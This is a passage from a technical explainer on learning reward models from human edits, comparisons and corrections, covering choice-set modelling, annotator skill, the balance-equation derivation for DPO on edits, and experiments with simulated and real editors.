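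The last column equals β · (r(y) − ρ), so rejections show how far each draft is above or below the fixed level ρ, as a rating with one threshold does.

The level ρ is useful only if it stays fixed. People have less reason to keep a mediocre draft of a short email, which they could write themselves in two minutes, than a mediocre draft of a contract. The level may also depend on expectations. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how it performed relative to what they expected. If people judge drafts the same way, ρ will rise as they get used to better ones, and they may later reject drafts they would accept now.

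Edits alone don't fix the scale of the reward, because doubling r and ρ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, as in the model with annotator skill. The ratio λ/β is the gain in reward that offsets one unit of editing, so a developer who knows how much work that unit takes can set the scale. For example, if a unit of editing takes one minute and a minute of the person's time counts as 1, then the gap between the poor and fair texts is worth one minute of work. Without knowing how much work a unit takes, the developer can't convert the gap into minutes or any other unit.

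Edit distance is a rough measure of effort. Correcting a year changes at most four characters but may take ten minutes of checking, while deleting a page takes a second. Acceptance also gives no information about errors the person missed.

### Which alternatives belong in the choice set

An annotator comparing responses chooses from those on the screen, but an editor chooses from alternatives they imagine, so the modeler has to assume a set of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set can make the estimated reward worse.

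Including every possible text in the set would be a serious mistake, because the many bad texts would together outweigh a good one. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about two million texts differ from a 100-word draft by one word. Suppose that the penalty λ for changing a word is 1, and that each change lowers β · r by 5, because a random word usually spoils a sentence. Each changed text then has a weight of e^(−6) relative to the unchanged draft, but together they outweigh it by about 5,000 to 1. The model would predict that people accept even a perfect draft only about once in 5,000 times. Raising λ to about 9.5 would bring the prediction up to one half, but λ would then reflect the size of the vocabulary as well as the effort of editing.

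A realistic choice set contains the few changes a person might consider. A developer could have a language model propose them, but the estimated reward would then depend partly on which changes the model suggested.

The kind of response someone gives can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, where the person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava. When the person switched the robot off, a system that considered that they could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad than a system that considered only the switching off. In another layout, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

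But when simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random, a system that assumed the choice was deliberate learned a worse reward than one that ignored which kind they picked. The accept, edit or reject model could go wrong in the same way because it treats every rejection as a decision not to edit. If someone always deletes flawed drafts out of habit, the model would count each deletion as evidence that no small edit could have saved the draft.

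### Why overestimating skill is the worse mistake

Writing a good correction is usually harder than picking the better of two texts, so the skill parameter for edits may differ from the one for comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a system assumes the wrong β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops (a person choosing when a robot should halt). It does not cover edits, though the same formula applies.

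Suppose someone picks an option whose true reward is s below that of the best option. If the system assumes a skill of β̂, it gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β̂ · s) under the true reward. The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially as the assumed skill rises.

For example, suppose A is better than B by 2, the prior gives equal probability to B being better by 2, and the annotator picks B by mistake. The probability that A is better then falls to 38% if the assumed skill is 0.25, 12% if it is 1, and 0.005% if it is 5. If the assumed skill were 5 for edits and 1 for comparisons, five correct comparisons with the same gap would be needed to cancel one mistaken edit.

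A system that underestimates skill learns more slowly and remains less certain than it should be. Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the system assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is false in general. Suppose one candidate reward favours the chosen option by 1 and another favours it by 3. A perfect chooser would pick that option under either reward. But with an assumed β of 1, the probability of the choice is 73% under the first and 95% under the second, so the second is the maximum-likelihood estimate even if the first is true.

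The case for underestimating β rather than overestimating it therefore depends more on their simulations. Simulated people gave feedback on 10 × 10 grids, where each of four tile colours had an unknown reward. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if it leads to behaviour no better than random. Assuming a β of 1 gave clearly higher regret than using the correct β when people were much less skilled than that, but about the same regret when they were more skilled. The estimated reward values were less accurate in the latter case, though, which could matter in training with a KL penalty.

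### Measuring skill for each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues fit β in a calibration phase. They tell people which reward function to use, ask for feedback, and choose the β that makes the responses most probable. Since the rewards are known, β is the only unknown in the formula. In the simulations, five responses for each of four reward functions were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

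A fitted β can compensate for some systematic biases. In simulations of people who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias. But fitting didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. No value of β described their behaviour well when this optimism was strong.

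The researchers then tested the method on seven people. Each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five known reward functions, on the same kind of grid. They made the demonstrations difficult by running the controls at six steps a second and letting the marker keep moving when the person pressed nothing. To test each reward function, they fitted β on the person's responses to the other four.

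| Feedback | Result of fitting β instead of assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| System chooses between the two | Lower regret | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, which left little for the fitted β to improve. The study had only 35 trials, five per person, so the p-values overstate the evidence if the test treated all trials as independent. People could also see the reward function on the screen. An annotator who is told to value brevity over detail may not judge texts by that rule as reliably as by their own taste, so calibration may not work as well for writing.

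The same person's skill can depend on how a question is asked. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred, and in one version also asked which of seven features, such as speed, mattered most. The extra question makes the feedback a choice among 14 combinations, somewhere between a comparison and an edit. In a small pilot, the average β for the comparison was 1.6 when people answered it alone and 5.65 when they also answered the second question. At a reward gap of 1, these values correspond to 83% and 99.6% correct.

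Many participants felt that the second question helped them compare, but the system had also picked pairs that differed in fewer features, which may have been easier to judge. In a follow-up, ten students preferred the driving style learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. The system asked 20 questions of each kind, so the richer version had the advantage of more answers. An annotator's β measured on comparisons may not apply to the same person's edits.

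### When a larger choice set is more informative

The most a comparison can provide is 1 bit, while a free choice from 16 options can provide up to 4. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the information gain in a way that shows when a larger choice set reaches its potential:

information gain = uncertainty about the response − average uncertainty about the response if the reward were known.

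More options increase the first term. They also increase the second if the person is unskilled, because the person's choices are spread over many options whatever the reward is.

To see how much is lost, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. In one, text A has a reward of 1 and text B has a reward of 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. With a skill of 1, comparing A and B gives 0.16 bits. If we add 14 irrelevant texts with a reward of 0 under both hypotheses and let the person choose freely among all 16, they pick A or B only 21% of the time. Any other choice gives no information about which hypothesis is true, so the information gain falls to 0.21 × 0.16 = 0.034 bits.

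Differences in editing effort can recover much of this loss, because an edit is most informative when the relevant changes are also the easy ones. If reaching any of the 14 irrelevant texts takes 3 more units of effort than reaching A or B, the person picks A or B 84% of the time, and the gain rises to 0.13 bits.

The result is different when there is more to learn. Suppose 16 versions are equally likely to be the best one, which has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. In a free choice, the person picks one of the 16. The alternative is a comparison between two further texts, chosen so that one is better by 1 if the best version is among a particular eight, and the other is better by 1 if it is among the remaining eight.

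| Skill β | Well-aimed comparison (bits) | Free choice from 16 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

The comparison is better below a skill of about 2, and the free choice is better above it. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in their grids. When people were equally skilled at every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high skill and comparisons were the most informative at low skill. They explain this with a toy problem in which a few options give strong evidence about the reward and many cautious options give weak evidence. An unskilled person who chooses freely often picks a cautious option, whereas a comparison can be limited to the two options that give strong evidence.

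This advantage depends on the system asking the right question. In the toy problem, a system without information about which aspect of the reward matters may present two options between which the person is indifferent. Comparing two of the 16 versions above would give only 0.125 bits even with a perfectly skilled annotator, because there is a seven in eight chance that neither is the best. An annotator who edits can go straight to the part of a text that needs changing, without the system having to identify it first.

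### Whether to start with demonstrations or comparisons

A common recommendation is to collect demonstrations first and then use comparisons for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues found support for this in simulated grids, where a system could ask ten questions, each requesting either a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at the start, when the system knew little, and comparisons were more useful later. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

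The simulated people in this experiment made no mistakes, and each answer ruled out every reward function that disagreed with it. These conditions are like those in the bottom row of the table above, where a free choice has its greatest advantage. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the rule is unreliable because the most informative kind of feedback depends on the person's skill. In one of their simulations, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A system that assumed a β of 1 for all three learned a worse reward, largely because it asked the wrong questions.

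Bıyık and colleagues argue for the same order without assuming that demonstrations are more informative. An unprompted demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but a system can choose better comparisons after seeing it. They present this as a theorem for their method, which picks each question for its immediate information gain. The proof works for a single question or for a series planned as a whole, but picking the best question at each step doesn't guarantee the best series.

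The argument also applies to edits. Users who correct drafts for their own purposes supply data unprompted, so it makes sense to learn from their edits first, then use comparisons to resolve what the edits leave unclear.

The time a person needs to answer also affects which kind of question is better. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. At a skill of 3 in the table above, the free choice gives 1.9 times as much information as the comparison, so it is the better use of time only if it takes less than 1.9 times as long. Choosing from a list of 16 versions might be quick enough. Finding and rewriting a faulty passage would often take too long, though it adds no time if the person was going to do it anyway.

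### Tests that include corrections

Jeon and colleagues combined several kinds of feedback in a case study with a simulated robot arm, which had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer first specified a reward function that worked in two training environments. Many reward functions that agreed with it there led to bad behaviour in two other environments. An improved trajectory from the designer then ruled out those that sacrificed too much efficiency to stay near the table, and one comparison ruled out the remaining bad ones. The example shows that an edit can supply information that a hand-written reward lacks, but the feedback contained no errors and the researchers chose it to illustrate the method.

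In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran a larger test in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They generated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For each type, they trained reward models on about 10,000 items and then trained an AI on each model.

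Each correction started with a clip of up to 50 steps from a partly trained AI. Expert AIs then acted from the clip's first state, and the best expert clip became the correction if it earned more reward than the original. The reward model then learned from the two clips as an ordinary Bradley-Terry pair, with the correction as the winner.

No type of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions, which assign a reward to a group of similar situations, generally did best, and other types matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations agreed less closely with the true reward than those learned from the other types. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the not necessarily optimal behaviour of the experts that determined the feedback. But close agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained AI performed.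 In some cases, moderate noise in the corrections improved its performance, possibly because it made the model rely less on pairs that were nearly equal.

The experiment shows that corrections can train a useful reward model, but not how valuable they are when people provide them. The simulated experts replaced the whole clip instead of changing a small part of it, and they did so without effort. The experiment compared equal numbers of corrections and comparisons, although a person might need much longer to produce a correction than to make a comparison.

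Training on pairs also discards most of the information in a larger choice set. Metz and colleagues define the choice set for a correction as all possible changes to the clip, but they train the reward model only to score the corrected clip above the original. In the example with 16 versions, suppose that a nearly perfect editor starts from a draft with a reward of 0 and chooses version 7. The full choice formula makes it almost certain that version 7 is the best. If the developer records only that version 7 beat the draft, the probability that it is the best rises only from 6% to 12%, because most of the evidence came from the editor choosing it over all 15 other versions.

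## Learning from edits to a language model's text

When someone edits a language model's draft and uses the result, the application can log the prompt x, the draft y and the final text y′. A developer who records only that y′ is better than y discards much of this information. The full log also supports other kinds of training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares the options mathematically and tests them with simulated users. The paper is aimed at writing and coding assistants, where people edit because they need the result, so the developer doesn't have to pay annotators.

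### Three signals in one edit

Suppose the draft is "Please find attached the report" and the user changes it to "Here's the report". The new version is an example of what the model should have written, and the user considers it better than the draft. The user replaced one word and deleted two, so the edit distance is 3, or 0.6 per word of the draft. This roughly measures how much work the user had to do to correct the draft.

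Each signal has its own training objective. To use the final text as a target, one maximises the average of

log π(y′ | x),

where π is the model in training. This is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. To use the preference, one treats y′ as the winner and y as the loser and trains with DPO, which maximises the average of

log σ(τ log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) − τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))).

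To use the cost, one first fits a function f(x, y) that predicts the edit distance from the prompt and the draft, by least squares. Reinforcement learning then minimises the average of

f(x, y) + τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), with y drawn from π.

Each objective leaves out some of the information in an edit. Imitation doesn't use the draft, DPO doesn't use the size of the edit, and the cost objective uses the amount of editing but not what the user wrote. If the user leaves a draft unedited, imitation makes that draft more likely, and the cost objective assigns it a cost of zero. The draft has no effect on DPO training, because the winner and the loser are the same text and their reward gap is always zero.

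A low cost doesn't always mean a good draft, since users also leave poor drafts unedited when editing takes too much effort.

Misra and colleagues also consider a combined objective, which adds the imitation objective, multiplied by a weight, to the DPO objective.

### Learning from edits that only improve the draft

Imitation works best if the user's final text is close to ideal. But someone in a hurry may fix the greeting and leave a clumsy second paragraph. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a system can learn from such partial corrections. In coactive learning, the system proposes something, and the user returns something better that need not be the best. If y* is the best possible response, the feedback y′ has to satisfy

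r(x, y′) − r(x, y) ≥ α · (r(x, y*) − r(x, y)),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the draft is worth 0 and the best text 10, an α of 0.2 means that the edited text must be worth at least 2.

Their basic algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y). It starts with all weights at zero and always proposes the response with the highest estimated reward. After each correction, it adds φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y) to the weights. If every correction meets the condition, then after T rounds the average regret, meaning the average shortfall from the best response, is at most

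2 · R · ‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where R is the greatest length of a feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. Corrections that fall short of the condition add a further term equal to their average shortfall divided by α.

The system proposed y because it scored highest under the current weights, so the update's dot product with those weights can't be positive, and the length of the weights after T rounds is at most 2R√T. The dot product of the final weights and the true weights w* equals the total improvement the user made over all rounds. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T · ‖w*‖. The user recovers at least a share α of the shortfall in each round, so the total shortfall is at most 2R√T · ‖w*‖ / α.

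If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes 1,600 rounds when α is 0.5 and 40,000 rounds when α is 0.1. Learning is therefore slower when the improvements are small, but still possible.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether ordinary behaviour provides such feedback, using records of 16 students who answered questions with Google. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the original, using relevance judgements from five other people. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks didn't change the ranking. The feedback remained accurate when the researchers deliberately showed some students worse rankings.

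Clicking takes much less effort than editing, but the feedback must meet the same condition. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied coactive learning to language models. They assumed only that an edited text improves on the draft, not that it is an ideal answer. The DPO objective above makes the same assumption.

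### Describing the user's preference in words

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tasks that Misra and colleagues later used. In each round of its framework, PRELUDE, the system receives a document and writes a summary or an email based on it. The aim is to keep the total edit distance between the system's drafts and the user's final versions low across rounds.

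Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and stores descriptions of what the user seems to want:

1. Find the earlier documents most similar to the new one, and have the language model merge the descriptions stored with them.
2. Write the draft according to the merged description.
3. If the user edits more than a set amount, ask the language model for a description that explains the edit, and store it. Otherwise, store the description that produced the draft.

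GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The system was not given the document types. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, inferred from the early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
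| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True description supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and about two thirds for emails. For summaries, using a single style description for all documents did worse than not learning at all, because a style that suits one type of document is wrong for another. Edits therefore have the same problem with hidden context as comparisons. The gap between the last two rows shows how much of the preference CIPHER still missed.

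Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 summaries to fit an assigned preference. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER's drafts and 98 for drafts written from the true description of the preference. Because these people were following instructions, the test shows little about how users edit to fit their own preferences.

### The balance equation

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a user who edits never chooses between two ready-made texts. Misra and colleagues give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry formula still holds. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user changes draft y into y′, and let c(x, y) be the expected edit distance from draft y. The model that minimises this cost with KL weight τ is

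π*(y | x), proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(−c(x, y)/τ).

The condition, called the balance equation, is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

For example, if the optimal model writes y′ four times as often as y, a user must be four times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y.

The Bradley-Terry form follows in four steps.

1. The pair can enter the data in two ways. The model writes y and the user changes it to y′, with probability π_ref(y | x) · q(y′ | x, y), or the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y, with probability π_ref(y′ | x) · q(y | x, y′).
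2. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y′ is the edited version. By the balance equation, these odds equal π_ref(y | x) · π*(y′ | x) / (π_ref(y′ | x) · π*(y | x)).
3. Inserting the formula for π* cancels both π_ref terms and leaves e^((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/τ).
4. Odds of e^z correspond to a probability of σ(z), so

P(y′ is the edited version) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / τ).

The reward in the formula is therefore −c(x, y)/τ, so the less people edit a text, the higher its reward. The main text of the paper omits τ from the result, but the proof in the appendix includes it. If two costs differ by 1 and τ is 0.1, the probability that the lower-cost text is preferred is over 99.99% with τ and 73% without it.

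The factor also affects training. Since the formula already divides costs by τ, the DPO loss that leads to π* has no multiplier τ in front of the log-ratios, and the theory uses this version. The experiments use the standard version, with a multiplier of 0.1 or 0.5. Even if the balance equation held, training would then apply only 10% or 50% of the intended KL weight, so the model would move further from its starting point than π* does.

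Pukdee and colleagues warned specifically about edited pairs because the winner depends on the loser. Deriving the Bradley-Terry formula from balance instead allows this dependence. But Misra and colleagues give only one example of a user who satisfies the balance equation. This hypothetical user produces each final text with the same probability whatever the draft was, effectively ignoring the draft and starting again.

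### Testing balance on three texts

The earlier example of a user who weighs reward against effort is a more realistic test. Suppose its poor, fair and good drafts, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, are equally common. If edits balanced according to this user's reward, with τ = 1, changing poor into fair would be e^1 = 2.72 times as likely as the reverse. The actual ratio is 0.333 / 0.063 = 5.26, so a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the reward gap between them as log 5.26 = 1.66 instead of 1.

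| Pair | Edit ratio required | Actual edit ratio | True reward gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, fair | 2.72 | 5.26 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Fair, good | 2.72 | 3.99 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Poor, good | 7.39 | 21.0 | 2 | 3.04 |

The excess again comes from the denominators of the choice probabilities, which are large when the draft or its near neighbours are good. The fit adds the logarithm of the denominator to the reward, so it overrates drafts that are easy to improve. A draft with a true reward of 0.5 that is one step away from a text with a reward of 3 can get a higher fitted reward than a draft with a true reward of 1 and no better text nearby. A developer who expects users to edit might accept this, but it would be a mistake if the model's output went straight to readers.

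Balance fits better in its own terms, which use edit cost instead of reward. The expected edit distances from the poor, fair and good drafts are 1.00, 0.53 and 0.15. With τ = 0.28, the cost gaps divided by τ are 1.67, 1.37 and 3.04, almost equal to the fitted gaps. In this example, preference learning would correctly estimate how much editing each draft causes but would exaggerate how much better one text is than another.

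The value 0.28 comes from the user's behaviour. Developers normally choose τ themselves to decide how far training may move the model, and the balance equation need not hold at the value they choose.

The example also assumes that an edit takes the same effort in both directions. Deleting is usually easier than adding, so a preference model fitted to real edits would tend to favour shorter texts even if they were no better. A developer could hardly detect this bias in a log, because after a user edits y into y′, the language model almost never generates exactly y′ for the same prompt. The log therefore contains edits from y to y′ but almost none from y′ to y.

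### Why imitation depends on how far edits go

Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of turning any draft into the best response. They measure the difference between two models by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no response in common.

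Under balance, if drafts came from π*, edits from y to y′ would be as frequent as edits from y′ to y, and the edited texts would have the same distribution as the drafts. From any other starting point, the second assumption ensures that edits move the distribution closer to π*:

distance(edited texts, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) · distance(drafts, π*).

With unlimited data, imitation reproduces the distribution of the edited texts, so it reduces the distance only as much as the users' edits did. In the example, the balance equation holds exactly if π* is defined by the fitted gaps, and the smallest chance of ending with the good text is one third. If the drafts are equally common at the start, one round of editing reduces the distance from 0.44 to 0.21, while the guarantee is only that it will be at most 0.29.

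Preference learning uses the ratio of edits in opposite directions. Suppose a second user leaves half the drafts unchanged without reading them, and otherwise edits like the first. This halves the probability of every edit, so the ratios stay the same. The table shows what a model would write after training on unlimited edits from each user, using the version of DPO without a multiplier.

| Model | Poor | Fair | Good |
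|---|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Imitation, first user | 14% | 31% | 56% |
| Imitation, user who skips half the drafts | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Preference learning, either user | 4% | 19% | 77% |
| Optimum for the true reward, τ = 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

A model trained by preference learning produces the good text more often than the true reward justifies, because the learned reward gaps are exaggerated. A model trained by imitation produces it too rarely, and the shortfall is larger with the user who edits less.

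Imitation can catch up if the developer repeats it. After a second round, in which the first user edits the newly trained model's drafts, the distance would fall from 0.21 to 0.10. Misra and colleagues prove that when such a system is retrained on ever larger batches of new edits, its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret shrinks towards zero.

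### How much data each method needs

The three main theorems bound a model's suboptimality, which is its expected edit cost plus the KL penalty, minus the same quantity for π*. In the formulas below, n is the number of edits, ε the error allowed, |Π| the number of candidate models and δ the accepted chance of failure. The formulas omit constants, and all the results assume that the candidates include π*.

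For imitation, on the order of log(|Π|/δ) / ε² edits are enough for a suboptimality of

ε + (1 − γ) · distance(π_ref, π*).

More data reduces ε but not the second term, which is small only if users usually reach the best text or the original model was already close to optimal. Another version of the bound averages over prompts, so a single prompt with a very low γ doesn't determine the result.

For preference learning, the required number is on the order of

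C · log(|Π|/δ) / (τ² · σ′(V)² · ε²),

and no term remains that more data can't remove. C measures coverage, meaning how much larger the errors can be on responses the trained model would write than on the pairs in the data. V is the largest reward gap that a candidate model can express, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This slope makes the guarantee weak in practice. At V = 5, the formula requires about 1,400 times as many edits as when V is close to 0. The full proof in the appendix has C² where the main text has C, which makes poor coverage more expensive still.

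Since γ doesn't appear in this formula, Misra and colleagues conclude that preference learning doesn't depend on how far edits go. Under balance, this is right about the policy that training ends at, but not about how many records it takes to get there. Their proof assumes that each pair is a draft from π_ref and an independent text from π*. Balance doesn't imply this, though it would hold for a user who ignored the draft and wrote as π* would. For the user who skips half the drafts, half of the pairs are two identical texts, so DPO would need at least twice as many records.

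Learning from the cost doesn't require the balance equation. The number of edits is on the order of

log(|Π|/δ) / ε² + K · D · log(|F|/δ) / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions and D, the eluder dimension, measures how complex that set of functions is. K is the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the original model's drafts. If the optimal model wrote only texts that the original model produces 1% of the time, K would be at least 100. To get this guarantee, the method has to be pessimistic and assign each draft the highest cost that any cost function consistent with the data would predict. This stops the language model from exploiting drafts whose cost the function underestimates, but it is impractical to compute for large models.

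The theorems suggest imitation when users rewrite thoroughly, preference learning when the edited pairs cover the relevant responses well, and cost learning when the cost is a simple function of the text and the original model produces good drafts fairly often. A developer can't easily measure γ, C or K in advance, which is a reason to try several methods.

### Results with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, DPO and the combined objective, but not cost learning, because it is difficult to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user, on summarisation and email tasks with hidden preferences like those in PRELUDE. A strong editor revised each draft to meet all the preferences for its type of document. A weak editor met only a random subset of them, which represents a lower γ with the same ideal text. The researchers collected 20,000 edits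 of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each kind of editor.

They then tested each trained model on 200 new documents, always with the strong editor, and repeated the test with three random seeds. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the number of words in the draft.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor in training | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
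|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped a great deal on summaries after training on the strong editor's edits and hardly at all after training on the weak editor's, as the theory predicts. On emails, the difference between the two editors was within the margin of error. DPO did equally well on emails with both editors, which also fits the theory. But on summaries its result depended on the editor, and with the strong editor it was worse than no training (1.08 against 0.95). The theorem allows for poor results when coverage is bad or balance fails, but it doesn't explain why edits from the more thorough user did more harm.

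The combined objective reached 0.21 in the same setting, less than a quarter of the original edit distance. One possible reason is that the imitation term directly raises the probability of the edited text, whereas DPO only widens the gap between the edited text and the draft, which it can do while making both less likely. Imitation doesn't fix all of DPO's problems, since models trained with either DPO or the combined objective tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 characters, but any remaining repetition would have added to the edit distance.

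The combined objective did not always perform best. A model trained with it on the weak editor's emails did no better than the untrained model, while one trained with DPO alone reached 0.34. Misra and colleagues suggest that the weight on the imitation term was wrong for this task. They had chosen the weight by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing the model's own drafts will need.

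The method in the last row of the table addresses this uncertainty by keeping all three trained models and choosing one for each new document. It chooses the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting a bonus that is larger for models it has rarely tried. Trying out the models produces some bad drafts. Across the four settings, the method's largest shortfall from the best-performing method in each was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined objective. The researchers count this as the best result, but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

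The pattern was similar when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user during testing. For summaries and training with the strong editor, DPO was again worse than no training (0.97 against 0.85), and the combined objective was again the best (0.18). This shows some robustness to a change of editor, but both editors were language models following the same written preferences.

The study used simulated editors instead of human users. A simulated editor told to produce "bullet points" or a "brief" text reads every draft and checks it against a list without tiring, while the people the theory describes might skip a draft or leave a fault because fixing it takes too long. The researchers also didn't measure whether the simulated editors satisfied the balance equation, so the experiment tests the methods but not the assumption behind DPO's guarantee. They measured success by the edit distance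 itself, so a model could score well by matching the editor's style even if its summaries were inaccurate.

The experiment also has no baseline trained on ordinary comparisons, so it can't show that edits are better feedback than comparisons. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) provides some evidence on this point. Its method builds a chain of revisions from feedback on particular passages and trains on each pair of neighbouring versions. This outperformed both standard comparisons and pairs made by rewriting the whole response. When a pair differs in only one place, it is clearer why the winner is better. If that is the reason for the advantage, small edits could help preference learning even though they make imitation less effective. That would also fit DPO's better result with the weak editor on summaries.

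## Edits and approvals made by people at work

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI system can learn from real people. They had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent, a language model that can also create files and run programs. Fifteen were computer science PhD students in at least their second year, who had the agent write abstracts for published papers from their titles and introductions. The other fifteen had experience in data analysis in fields such as healthcare and engineering, and had the agent make charts as web pages. All 30 were recruited to work on assigned tasks, so they had less at stake than someone editing their own paper.

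### How the agent learned from the experts

In each session, the agent proposed a plan and produced a first version. The expert could then send a message, edit the file directly, or change the plan or the list of criteria the result had to meet. Writers could also leave comments in the text, and chart makers could drag parts of a chart, which the interface translated into changes to the code. The agent revised its work after each round until the expert was satisfied.

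The agent learned in one of two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned each session into notes on the expert's preferences and working methods, and the agent read them before the next task. CIPHER similarly stores descriptions of a user's preferences. In the second method, the researchers trained the agent with DPO, using the final version as the winner and the agent's first version as the loser. They also tried pairing every earlier version in a session with every later one, but pairing the first with the last worked best.

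The measure of success was the share of criteria on the final list that the agent's first version met. A language model updated the list after every round to reflect what the expert had done. The agent produced its first version before the expert gave any feedback on the task, so it could draw only on earlier tasks.

| Method and task | No learning | After learning from earlier tasks | Final version, with the expert's help |
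|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, abstracts | 81.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Notes, charts | 77.0% | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| DPO, abstracts | 82.8% | 86.5% | 91.1% |
| DPO, charts | 69.0% | 81.1% | 93.8% |

All four gains from learning were statistically significant in paired tests, but each row is based on only five people. The paper reports the gain in the last row as 20.9%, but the gain calculated from its table is 12.1 points, or 17.5% in relative terms. On 30 new tasks of the same kinds, the agents that had learned scored 2 to 5 points higher than those that had not.

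### All actions compared with messages alone

Wang and colleagues tested whether edits and other actions add anything to written feedback. They used the sessions of ten experts whose agent had not learned between tasks, and produced one set of notes from everything these experts did and another from their messages alone.

| Source of the notes | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 80.8% | 66.4% |
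| Messages only | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| All actions | 84.9% | 75.6% |

Using all actions instead of messages alone raised the score by 3.0 points for abstracts and 7.6 for charts. Messages alone produced about a quarter of the total gain for abstracts and a sixth for charts. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and each column again represents five people.

The comparison doesn't isolate file edits, because "all actions" also includes comments and changes to the plan and the criteria. Seeing changes to the criteria could have given the agent an advantage in the test. If an expert adds "no gridlines" to the criteria for one chart, the same criterion may well appear in the criteria for the next, and an agent that saw the first change could anticipate it.

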